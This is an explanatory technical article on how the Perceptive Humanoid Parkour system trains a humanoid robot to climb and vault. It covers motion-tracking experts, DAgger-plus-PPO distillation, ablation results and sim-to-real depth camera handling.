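The random half of the data that did so badly on this climb probably contained more approaches than the variant with only two distances, so the amount of data does not explain the result. Wu and colleagues point out that a random half can be skewed towards one end of the range, leaving a gap where the policy has no example of when to place its hands. At 2 m/s, half the data instead worked much better than the two extremes. The paper reports only one score per task for each variant, and a different random half might have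 left gaps elsewhere.

The team also ran 20 further trials on each of four tasks to examine how the robot failed. At 1 m/s, both reduced variants failed when the robot mistimed the manoeuvre or stalled in front of the obstacle. With only the extreme distances, this happened 6 times on the 76 cm block and 7 times on the 94 cm block, and with half the data it happened 10 and 7 times.

The robot chose the wrong skill more often at 2 m/s. With only the extreme distances, it chose wrongly 12 times on the 58 cm block and 8 times on the 76 cm block, and it mistimed the manoeuvre once. With half the data, it chose the wrong skill 3 times on the lower block and mistimed the manoeuvre 3 times on the higher one. The full system had no failures at 1 m/s. At 2 m/s it chose the wrong skill 3 times across the two blocks and performed a manoeuvre incorrectly once.

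The difference between the speeds may come from the skill library. At 1 m/s the robot can only step or climb, but at 2 m/s it can also use two vaults. With more skills available, it has more chances to start the wrong one when the approach is unfamiliar.

### From one obstacle to several

Each training run contains only one obstacle, yet the real robot has completed courses with several. After each manoeuvre the robot goes back to walking or running, and the training data contain many transitions from there into every other skill. Each obstacle on a longer course is therefore similar to a situation the robot has trained on.

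It also helps that the policy's only input about earlier events is its own last action, so a robot that has just climbed down from a block and resumed walking is in much the same situation as one that has just set off. The distractor boxes may help too, since on a real course the next obstacle can come into view while the robot is still dealing with the current one.

The argument depends on the robot having time to recover its normal stride. If a second obstacle stands right behind the first, the robot reaches it in a pose that no training run contains. Similar gaps in the training data caused stalling and wrong choices in the reduced variants. Wu and colleagues do not report how much space the robot needs between obstacles. Their simulation test uses one obstacle at a time, so the evidence for longer courses comes from the hardware runs.

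## Training an expert for each skill

The joined runs specify where each part of the robot's body should be at every moment, but not the forces needed to reach those positions. For example, a run can show the pelvis rising over a wall without showing how hard the arms have to push. Wu and colleagues therefore trained one expert policy for each skill to find the joint targets that take a simulated G1 through those poses.

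The method is called motion tracking. At each time step, the policy receives the current pose from the reference motion. The closer the robot comes to matching that pose, the more reward the policy earns.

### From animated characters to robots

Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, showed how well this works for animated characters. Their simulated humanoid learned backflips, cartwheels and spin kicks, each from a few seconds of motion capture. It also learned a one-handed and a two-handed vault, which took 41 million and 87 million time steps of practice. At 30 steps a second, that is 16 and 34 days. (PHP's settings work out at about 7.9 billion steps per expert, 90 times as many as the two-handed vault.)

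Moving the method to real humanoids took several more years, and researchers often had to adjust the training for each movement. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Robotics* in August 2026) used one reward and one set of training settings for every movement. With its policies, a real G1 did two cartwheels in a row, sprinted, and jumped with a full turn in the air. PHP takes most of its expert training from BeyondMimic, and Xiaoyu Huang is a joint first author of both papers. BeyondMimic's tracking policies do not sense the terrain, so PHP had to add terrain sensing.

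### The reward

Six terms reward the expert for matching the reference. Four of them average the error over a selected set of body parts. The other two apply to the anchor, a single body part (apparently the pelvis) that stands for the position of the whole robot. Each term has the same form:

reward = e^(−mean squared error / scale²)

A perfect match earns 1, and an error equal to the scale earns 0.37.

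| Term | Scale | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Position of body parts | 0.3 m | 1 |
| Orientation of body parts | 0.4 radians (23°) | 1 |
| Velocity of body parts | 1 m/s | 1 |
| Rotation speed of body parts | 3.14 radians/s (half a turn per second) | 1 |
| Position of the anchor | 0.3 m | 1 |
| Orientation of the anchor | 0.4 radians (23°) | 1 |

Three penalties discourage movements that could harm a real robot or that it could not reproduce:

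- 0.1 times the squared change in the action since the previous step, which discourages jitter
- 10 times the total angle, in radians, by which joints exceed their limits
- 0.5 for each body part, apart from the hands and feet, that presses against another part of the robot with a force of more than 1 newton

No term rewards getting over the obstacle. If the robot follows the reference closely enough, it gets over anyway.

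If the tracked body parts have a root-mean-square position error of 0.15 m, the mean squared error is 0.0225, a quarter of 0.3², so the position term gives a reward of e^(−0.25), or 0.78. At 0.30 m, the reward is e^(−1), or 0.37. The reward therefore falls by 0.22 over the first 15 cm of error and by 0.41 over the next 15 cm. Beyond that the curve flattens, so a robot that is already half a metre off loses little reward by drifting further.

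Averaging over the body makes the position reward tolerant of a single misplaced hand. If the software tracks ten body parts (Wu and colleagues do not give the number) and one hand is 30 cm from its target while the rest are perfect, the position reward is still 0.90. The expert learns to place its hands properly because of the reward it loses afterwards. PPO takes future reward into account, discounting it by 1% for each step of delay, so an endless run of perfect steps is worth as much as 100 undiscounted ones. When a hand misses the ledge, the robot loses little reward at that moment, but its torso then stays below the edge and it loses reward for the rest of the climb.

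### What the expert knows

The expert receives the reference joint angles and speeds, its own joint angles and speeds, its pelvis rotation speed and its last action. It also receives three things that the real robot cannot measure directly:

- how far its pelvis is from the reference position and orientation, in the fixed coordinates of the simulated world
- the exact velocity of its pelvis
- a height scan covering a square of ground 0.7 m on each side

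Knowing the robot's exact position matters because the movement has to happen at a particular place. A robot can drift 20 cm to one side during a dance and carry on, but if it is 20 cm off when it reaches a wall, it puts its hands in the wrong place. At 2 m/s, a timing error of only a tenth of a second is enough to put it 20 cm off.

BeyondMimic allows for drift by moving the reference along with the robot. Before comparing body parts, the software moves the reference pose horizontally to the robot's position and turns it to face the same way, but keeps its original height. The robot can then match the pose perfectly even when it is in the wrong place. This makes sense for a real robot, which can only estimate its position. BeyondMimic also has an optional reward for the anchor's true position.

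PHP needs that reward. If its body terms use the same shift, a robot in a perfect pose 30 cm short of the wall would still earn the full reward from them, but its anchor position reward would fall to 0.37. The expert also observes this position error, so it can learn to lengthen a stride and catch up. It can't wait for a better moment, because the reference keeps advancing even if the robot falls behind.

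The expert uses the height scan to find the obstacle's actual edge, because Wu and colleagues vary the obstacle's size and angle without changing the reference motion. If the scan is centred on the robot, it reaches only 35 cm ahead, which the robot covers in less than a fifth of a second at 2 m/s. That is too little time to plan an approach, but the expert doesn't have to plan one because the reference motion already contains the run-up, the choice of skill and the moment to jump.

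### Allowing stronger actions

The only change Wu and colleagues made to the actions was to their scale. In BeyondMimic, an action of 1 moves a joint's target just far enough to produce a quarter of the motor's maximum torque, if the joint is still and in its neutral position. In PHP, it moves the target by one radian, or about 57°.

For example, the H1's knee has a stiffness of 320 and a torque limit of 300 newton-metres, so BeyondMimic's rule would move the target by 0.23 radians. Moving it a full radian would call for 320 newton-metres, more than the motor can produce. The G1's figures are different. Training begins with large random variations in the actions, so the wider scale makes the robot try forceful movements from the start. Wu and colleagues say they chose the wider scale because exploration was difficult, but they do not report a test comparing the two.

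### Where practice starts and stops

A robot that always began at the start of the run would have to master the run-up before it could practise the climb. Peng and colleagues avoided this by starting each attempt at a random point in the reference motion, with the character in the right pose and moving at the right speed. A character learning a backflip could begin in mid-air and, before it knew how to jump, discover that completing the turn earned reward.

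They also stopped an attempt as soon as the character's torso or head touched the ground, and gave it no further reward. Otherwise, much of the early training data would show characters struggling on the floor. Some characters trained without this early termination learned to lie there and mime the movement. Without it, the backflip score fell from 0.79 to 0.38 out of 1. With early termination but a fixed starting point, the score was 0.73, but the character only made a small hop backwards instead of flipping. Walking scored at least 0.97 in every version, so these choices matter mainly for difficult movements.

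BeyondMimic starts more attempts in the parts of the reference motion where the robot fails most often, a method called adaptive sampling. The software divides the motion into one-second sections and keeps a running failure rate for each. It also counts part of each section's failure rate towards the sections just before it, because the mistake that causes a fall usually comes a little earlier. It spreads a share of the attempts evenly across all sections so that the robot does not forget the easy ones.

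Here is an invented example for a five-second run, in which half of each failure rate also counts towards the previous second and 10% of attempts are shared equally:

| Second | Movement | Failure rate | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | Running | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | Hands reach the wall | 10% | 32% |
| 4 | Pull-up | 80% | 53% |
| 5 | Walking away | 10% | 8% |

Adaptive sampling starts 85% of attempts in the two seconds that determine whether the robot gets up, whereas uniform sampling would start 40% there.

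Liao and colleagues tested adaptive sampling on five movements. It reduced the training needed for a short goal celebration from 3,000 iterations to 1,500, and for a balancing exercise from 2,800 to 1,800. On three recordings of about three minutes each, policies trained without it still failed at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balance after 30,000 iterations. Policies trained with it completed all three recordings within 10,000.

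PHP's runs are much shorter, but most also combine a lot of easy walking with a brief, difficult manoeuvre. Wu and colleagues report that the expert for the high wall never learned any meaningful behaviour without adaptive sampling. They give no scores for this test and do not say whether the lower climbs also needed adaptive sampling.

An expert's attempt ends early when its tracking error exceeds 0.5 m, a limit the team later relaxed for the student. BeyondMimic checks for errors in the anchor's height and tilt and in the height of the hands and feet. Wu and colleagues follow that scheme but do not specify which distances the 0.5 m limit applies to. If it applies only to heights, a robot that reaches the wall late can still catch up, but one hanging below the edge when the reference motion is standing on top has to start again.

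### One expert or many skills at once

Wu and colleagues trained a separate expert for each skill to get high-quality movement from such dynamic skills. Each network has to learn only one kind of movement. Peng and colleagues had seen the risk of mixing skills when a policy rewarded for matching either a front flip or a side flip could learn only some of the movements. In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a "generality barrier", where policies follow movements less accurately as the library becomes more varied.

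That barrier may be temporary. In October 2026, *SuperMimic* reported a single policy that followed all 129,514 test motions without a failure after 9.8 hours of training on two GPUs. Its results do not yet extend to parkour, where PHP's experts have to fit each movement to an obstacle that varies. The work covers only flat ground, and the test motions overlap with the training motions, according to Nomura analysts cited by Zhao Ying on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026).

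Wu and colleagues don't publish success rates for their experts, so when the final policy fails on a 76 cm block, readers can't tell whether the expert could have climbed it from the same position.

### Training without human movement

The first alternative the team tried was velocity tracking, which rewards a robot for moving at the commanded speed and lets it work out how to get over obstacles. This method produced the simulated G1 that never learned to climb with its arms. The team used the standard G1 settings in IsaacLab, a widely used training program, and gave the robot a 2 m run-up to each obstacle. The obstacles rose from 0.3 m to 1 m in ten levels, and the robot moved between levels much as the H1 had.

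At both 1 and 2 m/s, this policy succeeded in every single-obstacle simulation trial at 36 cm but failed every trial at 58 and 76 cm, even though it received exact ground heights.

Raising the height gradually probably helps less than one might expect. If the levels are evenly spaced, each adds about 8 cm. A robot that can step onto a 30 cm block can reach 38 cm by lifting its foot higher, but at some point it has to stop stepping and start climbing with its arms. No movement between the two gets the robot across, so none earns the reward for doing so. For a person 1.8 m tall, the equivalent of the 58 cm block would be about 80 cm high.

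A policy trained by reward alone can score well by finding an easier solution than the intended motion. Peng and colleagues trained a character to hit a target with a ball. Without a reference motion, it hit the target in 93% of trials by running at it with the ball. When it also had to imitate a baseball pitch, it hit the target in 75%. Wang, Mungai and colleagues, in *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*, describe the same trade-off for robots: policies trained only on the task adapt well but move less naturally, while those that track a reference are often brittle outside their training data.

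The ball-throwing test also shows that imitating a fixed reference motion is not enough when the target moves. A character that only copied the pitch hit the target in 5% of trials. PHP's experts can rely on imitation because each reference comes with an obstacle in nearly the right place.

### Imitating a style instead of a sequence

The team also tried an adversarial motion prior (AMP), a method that two of PHP's leaders, Abbeel and Angjoo Kanazawa, helped to develop in 2021. AMP uses human recordings but does not require the robot to be in a particular pose at a particular time. A second network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from the recorded ones, and the policy earns reward for movements that this network classifies as recorded. The policy earns a separate reward for the task. It can then find its own transitions between skills, which would make motion matching unnecessary.

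Wu and colleagues trained a robot with code from AMP's original developers. It walked steadily and followed speed commands but failed at most of the obstacles, especially the harder ones. The style reward may be part of the reason, because walking up to a block and stopping is still humanlike movement. If the team used PHP's whole library, 88% of the recorded movement was standing, walking and running.

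Wu and colleagues left AMP out of their formal comparison because its performance can depend heavily on implementation details and tuning, which they did not have time to explore fully. This was fairer than publishing a low score for a poorly tuned version, but PHP therefore has no measured comparison with a method that learns from human movement and finds its own transitions.

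## Combining the experts in one policy

Each expert performs only one skill and depends on information that the real robot lacks. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a single student policy to perform all of the skills using only the robot's own sensors and the velocity command.

Another way to combine the experts is to keep them and train a policy to switch between them. Rudin, He and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Parkour in the wild* with nine skills on the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The switching policy did well on most terrains but stopped using some of the skills, so it always failed on the terrains that needed them. It also failed completely at an obstacle that required mixing jumping and climbing, because it could only run one skill at a time. A single student avoids hard switches between experts, but it has to recognise from the camera which expert applies and predict what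 that expert would do.

### How DAgger works

The most obvious way to copy an expert is to record its runs and train a student to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. But the student's mistakes lead it into states that the recordings do not contain. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes an example from Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The student often got stuck against an obstacle because no recording showed how to get away, and adding more recordings did not help.

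Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger, collects the data while the student is in control:

1. The student controls the robot for a while, mistakes included.
2. In every state the student reaches, the software computes the action the expert would have taken and stores it as a label.
3. Training adjusts the student's network to bring its actions closer to the labels.
4. The improved student takes control again and reaches new states, which the expert labels in turn.

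In a racing game, a student trained this way stopped falling off the track after 15 training rounds of one lap each, while one trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off no matter how many laps it learned from.

The original algorithm keeps every label it collects and retrains on all of them. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), this isn't necessary, and large networks often learn from each new set of data in turn. PHP's settings suit the second approach. In each iteration, 16,384 simulated robots take 24 steps each, which gives 393,216 states. The software divides these into 96 batches and goes through them twice, updating the network 192 times.

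Ross and colleagues also proved how much DAgger can help. Suppose a run lasts 200 steps, a bad step adds a penalty of at most 1, and the student chooses the wrong action 0.1% of the time. With ordinary copying, the extra penalty over a run can reach 200² × 0.001, or 40. With DAgger, the limit is roughly u × 200 × 0.001, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra penalty is around 1 or less if the expert can recover within a few steps, but if recovery is impossible, u can be as large as 200, which brings the limit back to 40.

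A missed pull-up is close to the second case, because by the time the expert could correct it, the reference motion has already reached the standing pose on top of the wall.

### Why imitation alone fails on a climb

When Wu and colleagues trained the student with DAgger alone, it got over the 76 cm block at 1 m/s in 3% of simulated trials, compared with 95% for the full system. The DAgger-only student placed its hands correctly but consistently stalled during the pull-up.

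Their explanation is that the pull-up depends on a burst of torque lasting only a few time steps, while the imitation loss is averaged over all of them. An invented example shows how little a burst that is too weak adds to the average loss. Suppose a climb lasts 100 steps, and for five of them the expert sets an arm joint's target 1 radian beyond its actual position. Suppose the robot needs at least 90% of the resulting torque to lift its torso.

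| | Error in the 5 burst steps | Error in the other 95 steps | Mean squared error | Torque in the burst | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.2 rad too low | none | 0.0020 | 80% | Stalls |
| Student B | 0.2 rad too high | none | 0.0020 | 120% | Gets up |
| Student C | 0.05 rad too low | 0.05 rad | 0.0025 | 95% | Gets up |

The DAgger loss is the same for students A and B and highest for C, although only A fails. Averaging over all 29 joints makes A's error count for even less. If four arm joints have that error and the rest are perfect, the loss is only 0.0003.

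The example does not show why the student would undershoot more often than overshoot. The squared-error loss is probably part of the reason. If the student cannot tell from its inputs whether the burst should begin now or a few steps later, the action with the lowest expected loss is between the expert's actions for those two cases. If the expert's target is equally likely to be 1 radian ahead or 0.1, the best guess is 0.55, which is too weak for a pull-up. Rudin and colleagues describe a similar problem in their distillation, where experts chose different actions in states that looked alike to the student.

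Wu and colleagues inferred the weak burst from the way the robot stalled and did not publish torque measurements. The weak burst may not be the only fault in the student trained with DAgger alone. They describe DAgger as effective for easier movements such as stepping, but this student stepped over the 36 cm obstacle at 2 m/s in only 63% of trials.

An older remedy, which Ross and Bagnell proposed in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), is to score an action by its consequences. The student runs until a randomly chosen moment and tries an action, then the expert takes over, and the software records the total penalty from there on. A weak pull-up would score badly if the expert could not recover from it. However, each run yields only one measurement.

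### The combined loss

PHP gets information about consequences from PPO, the algorithm that trained the experts. The student minimises

loss = (1 − w) × PPO loss + w × imitation loss

where w is the imitation weight. At iteration k of 20,000,

w = the larger of 0.1 and 1 − k/10,000

| Iteration | Imitation weight | PPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
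| 9,000 to 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

PPO penalises a weak burst through the reward lost afterwards, as it did when an expert misplaced a hand. If a run ends 100 steps early, the discounted loss equals the reward for about 63 perfect steps.

Imitation comes first because PPO's early updates are noisy and could undo what the student has learned from the experts. By the time PPO dominates, the student already puts its hands in the right place, so PPO mostly has to strengthen actions that are nearly right. The student therefore starts with much smaller random variations in its joint targets, 0.01 radians (roughly half a degree) compared with about 1 radian for the experts. The software also keeps the learning rate fixed for the first 1,000 iterations before adjusting it.

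The two losses measure different things, so their weights do not show how much influence each has. Wu and colleagues also list a coefficient of 10 for the imitation loss, but their formula does not include it. If this coefficient multiplies the imitation term, imitation has more influence at the end than its weight of 0.1 suggests.

The student practices each skill equally, with starting points spread evenly over that skill's runs. Unlike the experts, it does not use adaptive sampling, which would neglect jittery movements that succeed in simulation but often go wrong on the real robot.

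### Mirrored movements and missing labels

Many manoeuvres work equally well with either leg in front, but each reference motion shows only one version. The student does not see the reference, so it may lead with the right leg when the reference leads with the left. It still clears the obstacle, but its feet can be more than 0.5 m from their positions in the reference, and under the experts' rule the run would end as a failure. PPO would then receive contradictory signals about a movement that works.

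Wu and colleagues therefore raised the permitted error gradually from 0.5 m to 1 m. This lets a mirrored vault continue, but the student still loses some reward. If two of ten tracked body parts are 0.6 m out of place and the others are perfect, the position reward falls from 1 to 0.45.

The looser limit creates a problem for DAgger. Each expert's training runs ended when it strayed more than 0.5 m from its reference, so its actions beyond that distance may be meaningless. When the student is beyond the experts' limit but within its own, the software switches off the imitation loss and the student learns from PPO alone.

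### Testing the loss and the reward

The team compared variants of the student in the same single-obstacle simulation it used to test the joined clips. The full system's scores come from the second of two comparisons.

| | 1 m/s, 58 cm | 1 m/s, 76 cm | 1 m/s, 94 cm | 2 m/s, 36 cm | 2 m/s, 58 cm | 2 m/s, 76 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| DAgger alone | 16% | 3% | 12% | 63% | 9% | 10% |
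| RL alone, from depth images | 7% | 8% | – | 78% | 19% | 14% |
| DAgger and RL, reward for staying alive | 100% | 90% | 96% | 94% | 91% | 84% |
| DAgger and RL, reward for pelvis tracking | 100% | 79% | 75% | 100% | 92% | 87% |
| Three-layer network | 99% | 2% | 0% | 98% | 89% | 81% |
| Four-layer network | 100% | 94% | 8% | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| 8,192 simulated robots | 94% | 60% | 68% | 97% | 79% | 75% |
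| 4,096 simulated robots | 97% | 0% | 59% | 94% | 65% | 58% |

The policy trained by RL alone had no experts to copy. It used the student's inputs and learned directly from the joined runs with the experts' tracking reward. It cleared the 36 cm obstacle at 1 m/s in 95% of trials but rarely cleared anything higher. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding such movements by trial and error. Learning was probably also harder because the policy was rewarded for matching a reference motion that was not among its inputs.

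DAgger or RL alone only occasionally gets the robot over the higher obstacles, but together they succeed at least 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues report that adding RL also lowers the imitation loss. This may be because a student that completes the pull-up goes on to pass through the same states as the expert, where the expert's actions are easier to match.

The reward can be much simpler than the experts' reward. A policy trained with a reward for staying alive and making progress, with no terms for matching the reference, scored between 84% and 100%. Wu and colleagues suggest that this simpler reward may be enough for larger sets of skills, where detailed rewards would take more work.

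Even in this variant, the reference still influenced the student, because the imitation loss tied the student to experts that follow it. If the variant also kept the usual limit on tracking error, and that limit counts horizontal distance, a robot that stalled at a wall would fall too far behind the reference and stop earning reward. Wu and colleagues do not define the alive reward precisely enough to tell whether both conditions held.

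Perceptive Humanoid Parkour describes both simpler rewards as comparable to full-body tracking on difficult skills. That is fair for the alive reward but generous for pelvis tracking, which lost 16 percentage points on the 76 cm block at 1 m/s and 25 on the 94 cm one. Pelvis tracking provides more information than the alive reward, so its worse results there are odd. The team does not report repeating the training, so some of the gap could be chance.

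### Smaller networks and fewer simulations

The full student has five hidden layers, starting with 2,048 units and halving at each layer. The four-layer version drops the largest layer, and the three-layer version drops the two largest, which leaves the same layer sizes as an expert's network. Counting the connections gives roughly 3 million, 0.8 million and 0.2 million weights, excluding the part that processes the image. The test changes width and depth together, so it can't show which matters more.

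Reducing the network harmed some skills much more than others. The three-layer student still climbed the 58 cm block at 1 m/s almost every time but nearly always failed on the 76 and 94 cm blocks. The four-layer student could climb the 76 cm block but still failed at 94 cm. In a further 20 trials on each of the two higher blocks, the three-layer student failed every time, and the four-layer student failed 19 times on the 94 cm block. Wu and colleagues classed every failure in these trials as incorrect behaviour, meaning that the student had not learned a workable movement.

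At 2 m/s the same small networks scored at least 81%. Momentum may help, and the fast climbs use different clips.

When trained with a quarter of the simulated robots, the student failed every trial on the 76 cm block at 1 m/s but climbed the higher 94 cm block in 59% of trials. Difficulty alone can't explain this result, and it seems more likely that the student happened not to learn one particular climb. Rudin and colleagues saw something similar when they used RL to train on many terrains from scratch. Their policy learned a subset of the terrains and never recovered the others.

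At 2 m/s, the student trained with a quarter of the robots also chose the wrong skill 4 times in 20 on the 58 cm block and 7 times in 20 on the 76 cm block. It performed the movement incorrectly 5 times on the 58 cm block and 3 times on the 76 cm block.

The figures for half the robots are inconsistent. In the main test, this student failed 40% of trials on the 76 cm block at 1 m/s and 32% on the 94 cm block. At those rates, 20 trials would produce about eight failures on the lower block and six on the higher one, but Wu and colleagues counted one and none in a shorter test. Perhaps that test used easier starting positions or a different copy of the policy.

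If all versions trained for the same 20,000 iterations, those with fewer robots also practiced less, with about 2 billion steps for the smallest version compared with 7.9 billion for the full system. Someone with fewer processors might recover some of the lost performance by training longer, but the team did not report trying this.

The test also leaves out memory. Rudin and colleagues found that their student needed a memory component to extract useful information from depth images, partly because an obstacle can leave the camera's view before the robot has crossed it. PHP's student gets past these obstacles without one, so memory isn't essential for them, though it might still help.

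### Fine-tuning after distillation

Parkour in the Wild also combines DAgger with RL, but uses them one after the other. Rudin and colleagues first distilled nine experts into one student with DAgger alone. They then removed the experts and trained the student further with RL on the original nine terrains, a mixed parkour course and 3D scans of rubble from search-and-rescue training sites.

| Terrain | After DAgger | After RL |
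|---|---|---|
| Climbing up | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Climbing down | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Stepping stones | 73.0% | 98.8% |
| Parkour course, new in the RL stage | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Rubble scans not used in training | 14.9% | 94.9% |

At first, the student steadily got worse during the second stage, RL. Rudin and colleagues solved this with three changes. They added noise to the student's actions during distillation so that it could already cope with the random variations RL would introduce. They chose cautious RL settings. They also froze the student at the start of the RL stage while they trained the critic, the network that estimates future reward, because a poor critic would reinforce the wrong actions. *GuideWalk* (2026) describes another way to prepare the critic, by training it during distillation.

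Running RL after imitation suits a robot that can already do most of the task by then. ANYmal's student climbed in 98.1% of trials before RL began. PHP's student, after DAgger alone, climbed the 76 cm block in only 3% of trials, so RL would have had few successes to build on. Wu and colleagues used RL during distillation to fix faults in the imitation, whereas Rudin and colleagues used it afterward, mainly to adapt a working policy to new terrain. Neither group reports a direct comparison of the two approaches on the same robot.

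Wu and colleagues tried continuing with RL alone after the imitation weight had fallen, and the robot often developed jittery, unnatural movements. Many sequences of joint targets can get a robot over a box and earn nearly the same reward. The imitation loss keeps the student near one smooth sequence, and without it PPO can drift toward the others. The penalty for abrupt changes in the action evidently wasn't enough to prevent this.

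ANYmal's second stage worked without experts, perhaps because the robot has only 12 joints to control. Its reward also restrained the movement more by penalizing joint speed, torque and the acceleration of the body and feet.

Keeping the imitation loss also gives the student less freedom to adapt the experts' movements to its camera. The ANYmal climbing expert stopped very close to a box, which was harmless with a perfect height map but put the top of the box out of the camera's view. During fine-tuning, the student learned to stop further back and tilt its body to see the top. PHP's experts never needed a camera either, but its student must keep copying them.

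Fine-tuning also makes it easier to add terrain later. Rudin and colleagues' student succeeded 54.4% of the time at climbing down onto stepping stones. When they trained again with 3% of the practice on that terrain, success rose to 92.4%, with little change on other terrains. Wu and colleagues do not report adding a skill to a finished student.

### When adding RL helps

Two other Amazon FAR projects tested the combination and got opposite results. In *LadderMan*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a G1 to climb ladders by combining PPO with a term that keeps the student close to its experts, and gradually weakening that term. On three real ladders, the robot succeeded in 9, 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2, 0 and 0 without RL.

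The robot took about 3.4 seconds per rung, so sudden bursts of torque are unlikely to be the main reason RL helped. Zhao and colleagues instead point to small errors that build up and to ladders intermediate between those their experts had practised on.

Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026), six of whom also worked on PHP, tested PHP's combined loss in *RPL* on a G1 that had to cross slopes, stairs and stepping stones. The policy learned faster and reached harder versions of every terrain with DAgger alone than with the combined loss.

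To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues compared the gradients for each pair of terrains. A gradient gives the direction in which a terrain's training data would change the network. With DAgger alone, the gradients partly agreed early in training, so an update that helped on stairs tended to help on slopes too. With RL added, the gradients soon became almost unrelated, and each update helped mainly one terrain. Zhang and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in the combined loss itself. They think changing the rewards or correcting the conflicting gradients could solve the problem, but they did not try because DAgger already worked well enough.

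RL helped PHP greatly, even though its skills differ at least as much as stairs and slopes do. The reason may be how well the students performed after imitation alone. RPL's student could match its experts on all four terrains without RL, so RL had little to improve and could still cause interference. With imitation alone, the students for walls and ladders failed most of the time.

Later papers have used each approach. *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) uses the same kind of combined loss to train a robot to carry objects, and holds the RL weight at 0.9 for the last 20,000 iterations. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) uses imitation alone. The expert controls the robot at first, and control gradually shifts to the student.

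### What a builder should watch for

Even a builder who plans to add RL should first train a student with DAgger alone, to see how much RL would have to fix. The student's success rate should be compared with each expert's from the same starting positions. Wu and colleagues do not publish those expert rates. If the student nearly matches the experts, RL may slow it down. If the student reaches the right pose and then stalls, plotting its joint torques beside the expert's should show whether its burst of torque is too weak.

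The imitation loss is a poor predictor of whether the robot will succeed. Zhang and colleagues trained four versions of their student with similar final losses. One crossed the whole simulated course in all ten attempts in each direction, while the others managed at most two. Average success can also mislead, because a student can master most skills and lose one completely. Each skill, height and speed needs its own score, and if a skill scores zero, it is worth retraining with a different random seed before blaming the network or the data.

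Success rates also don't measure jitter, since a shaking robot can still get over a simulated wall. To detect it, someone has to watch the movements or measure how abruptly the joint targets change, especially late in training, when the imitation weight is low.

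## Carrying the policy from simulation to the real robot

The student trains only in simulation, where the depth camera is perfect by default. The real camera's images are grainy and delayed, and its exact position is unknown. The real floor, joints and motors also differ from their simulated versions. Wu and colleagues matched the simulated camera to the real one as closely as they could, then randomly varied what they could not match.

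### Rendering the depth images

A depth image of 58 by 87 pixels holds 5,046 distances, so one image for each of the 16,384 simulated robots requires about 83 million distances. Wu and colleagues calculated these with Warp, Nvidia's software for running simulations on graphics processors.

Zhang and colleagues, who used Warp for RPL, describe how the software calculates depth. For each pixel, it sends a ray from the camera and records the distance to the first surface the ray hits, which may be the terrain or the robot itself. Including the robot matters because its arms swing through the picture, and a policy trained without them could mistake a real arm for an obstacle. Rebuilding the moving limbs for every image would be slow, so the software keeps each body part's shape fixed and converts the ray into that part's coordinates.

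With 1,024 robots and one camera each, an iteration took 1.3 seconds this way, compared with 6.6 seconds with IsaacLab's Warp camera and 35.6 seconds with the camera in IsaacGym, an older simulator. At those speeds, 20,000 iterations would take about 7 hours this way and more than 8 days with IsaacGym's camera. Wu and colleagues do not say whether PHP used the same code.

A small convolutional network, which detects local patterns such as edges, then reduces each image to 32 numbers. The student has to infer the obstacle's distance, height and angle from those numbers.

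### Finding where the real camera points

A small error in the camera's angle can make one obstacle look like another. If the camera points 2.5° higher than it did in training, the top of a block 2 m away appears about 9 cm too low, which is half the height difference between the 58 cm and 76 cm blocks.

Wu and colleagues calibrated the simulated camera using the robot's own body. They put the real and simulated robots in the same poses and looked for the camera position that made the body fill the same region of both images. The method needs no special target because the simulator already contains the robot's shape. It relies on accurate joint readings, though, since an arm 2° from its reported angle would also appear in the wrong place.

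During training, the researchers randomly moved the camera by up to 2.5 cm and rotated it by up to 2.5° from its calibrated position. This makes the student policy less likely to rely on the exact image row where an edge appears. The edge's height above the floor in the same image is a more reliable guide, because tilting the camera moves the edge and the floor together.

The allowance covers small errors, but a G1's camera can move much further. In *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, the researchers tilted the robot's neck up by about 10°, but the neck sometimes slipped back when the robot bent down, so the policy received depth images unlike any in its training. A slip of that size would be four times what PHP's student trained with.

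### Making the simulated picture worse

The RealSense measures depth by comparing two infrared images taken from slightly different positions. The comparison often fails at the edges of objects, on some surfaces and very close to the camera, which leaves gaps in the depth image. Wu and colleagues borrowed a noise model that had already worked on the four-legged robot ANYmal. It deletes or shuffles pixels along edges, adds slowly drifting holes to the image and blanks a few columns on the left, where the camera has a blind spot at short range.

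They added two errors of their own: a random offset of up to 3 cm in either direction and, separately for each pixel, random noise with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The noise is easier to cope with because averaging over 100 pixels on a flat surface typically reduces it to 0.3 cm. The offset probably applies to the whole image, in which case averaging doesn't remove it, and the student has to learn movements that still work when the wall is up to 3 cm nearer or further than it appears. *PRIOR* (2026), which trained a different humanoid to walk over rough terrain, used similar errors, with an offset of up to 4 cm and noise of 2 cm.

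The ANYmal model ends by blurring the image, a step Wu and colleagues left out. Blurring both the simulated and the real images hides fine details that differ between them, but it also mixes the depths on either side of an edge. If neighbouring pixels have depths of 1, 1, 3 and 3 m, a mild blur could change them to 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3 m, creating false surfaces at 1.5 and 2.5 m.

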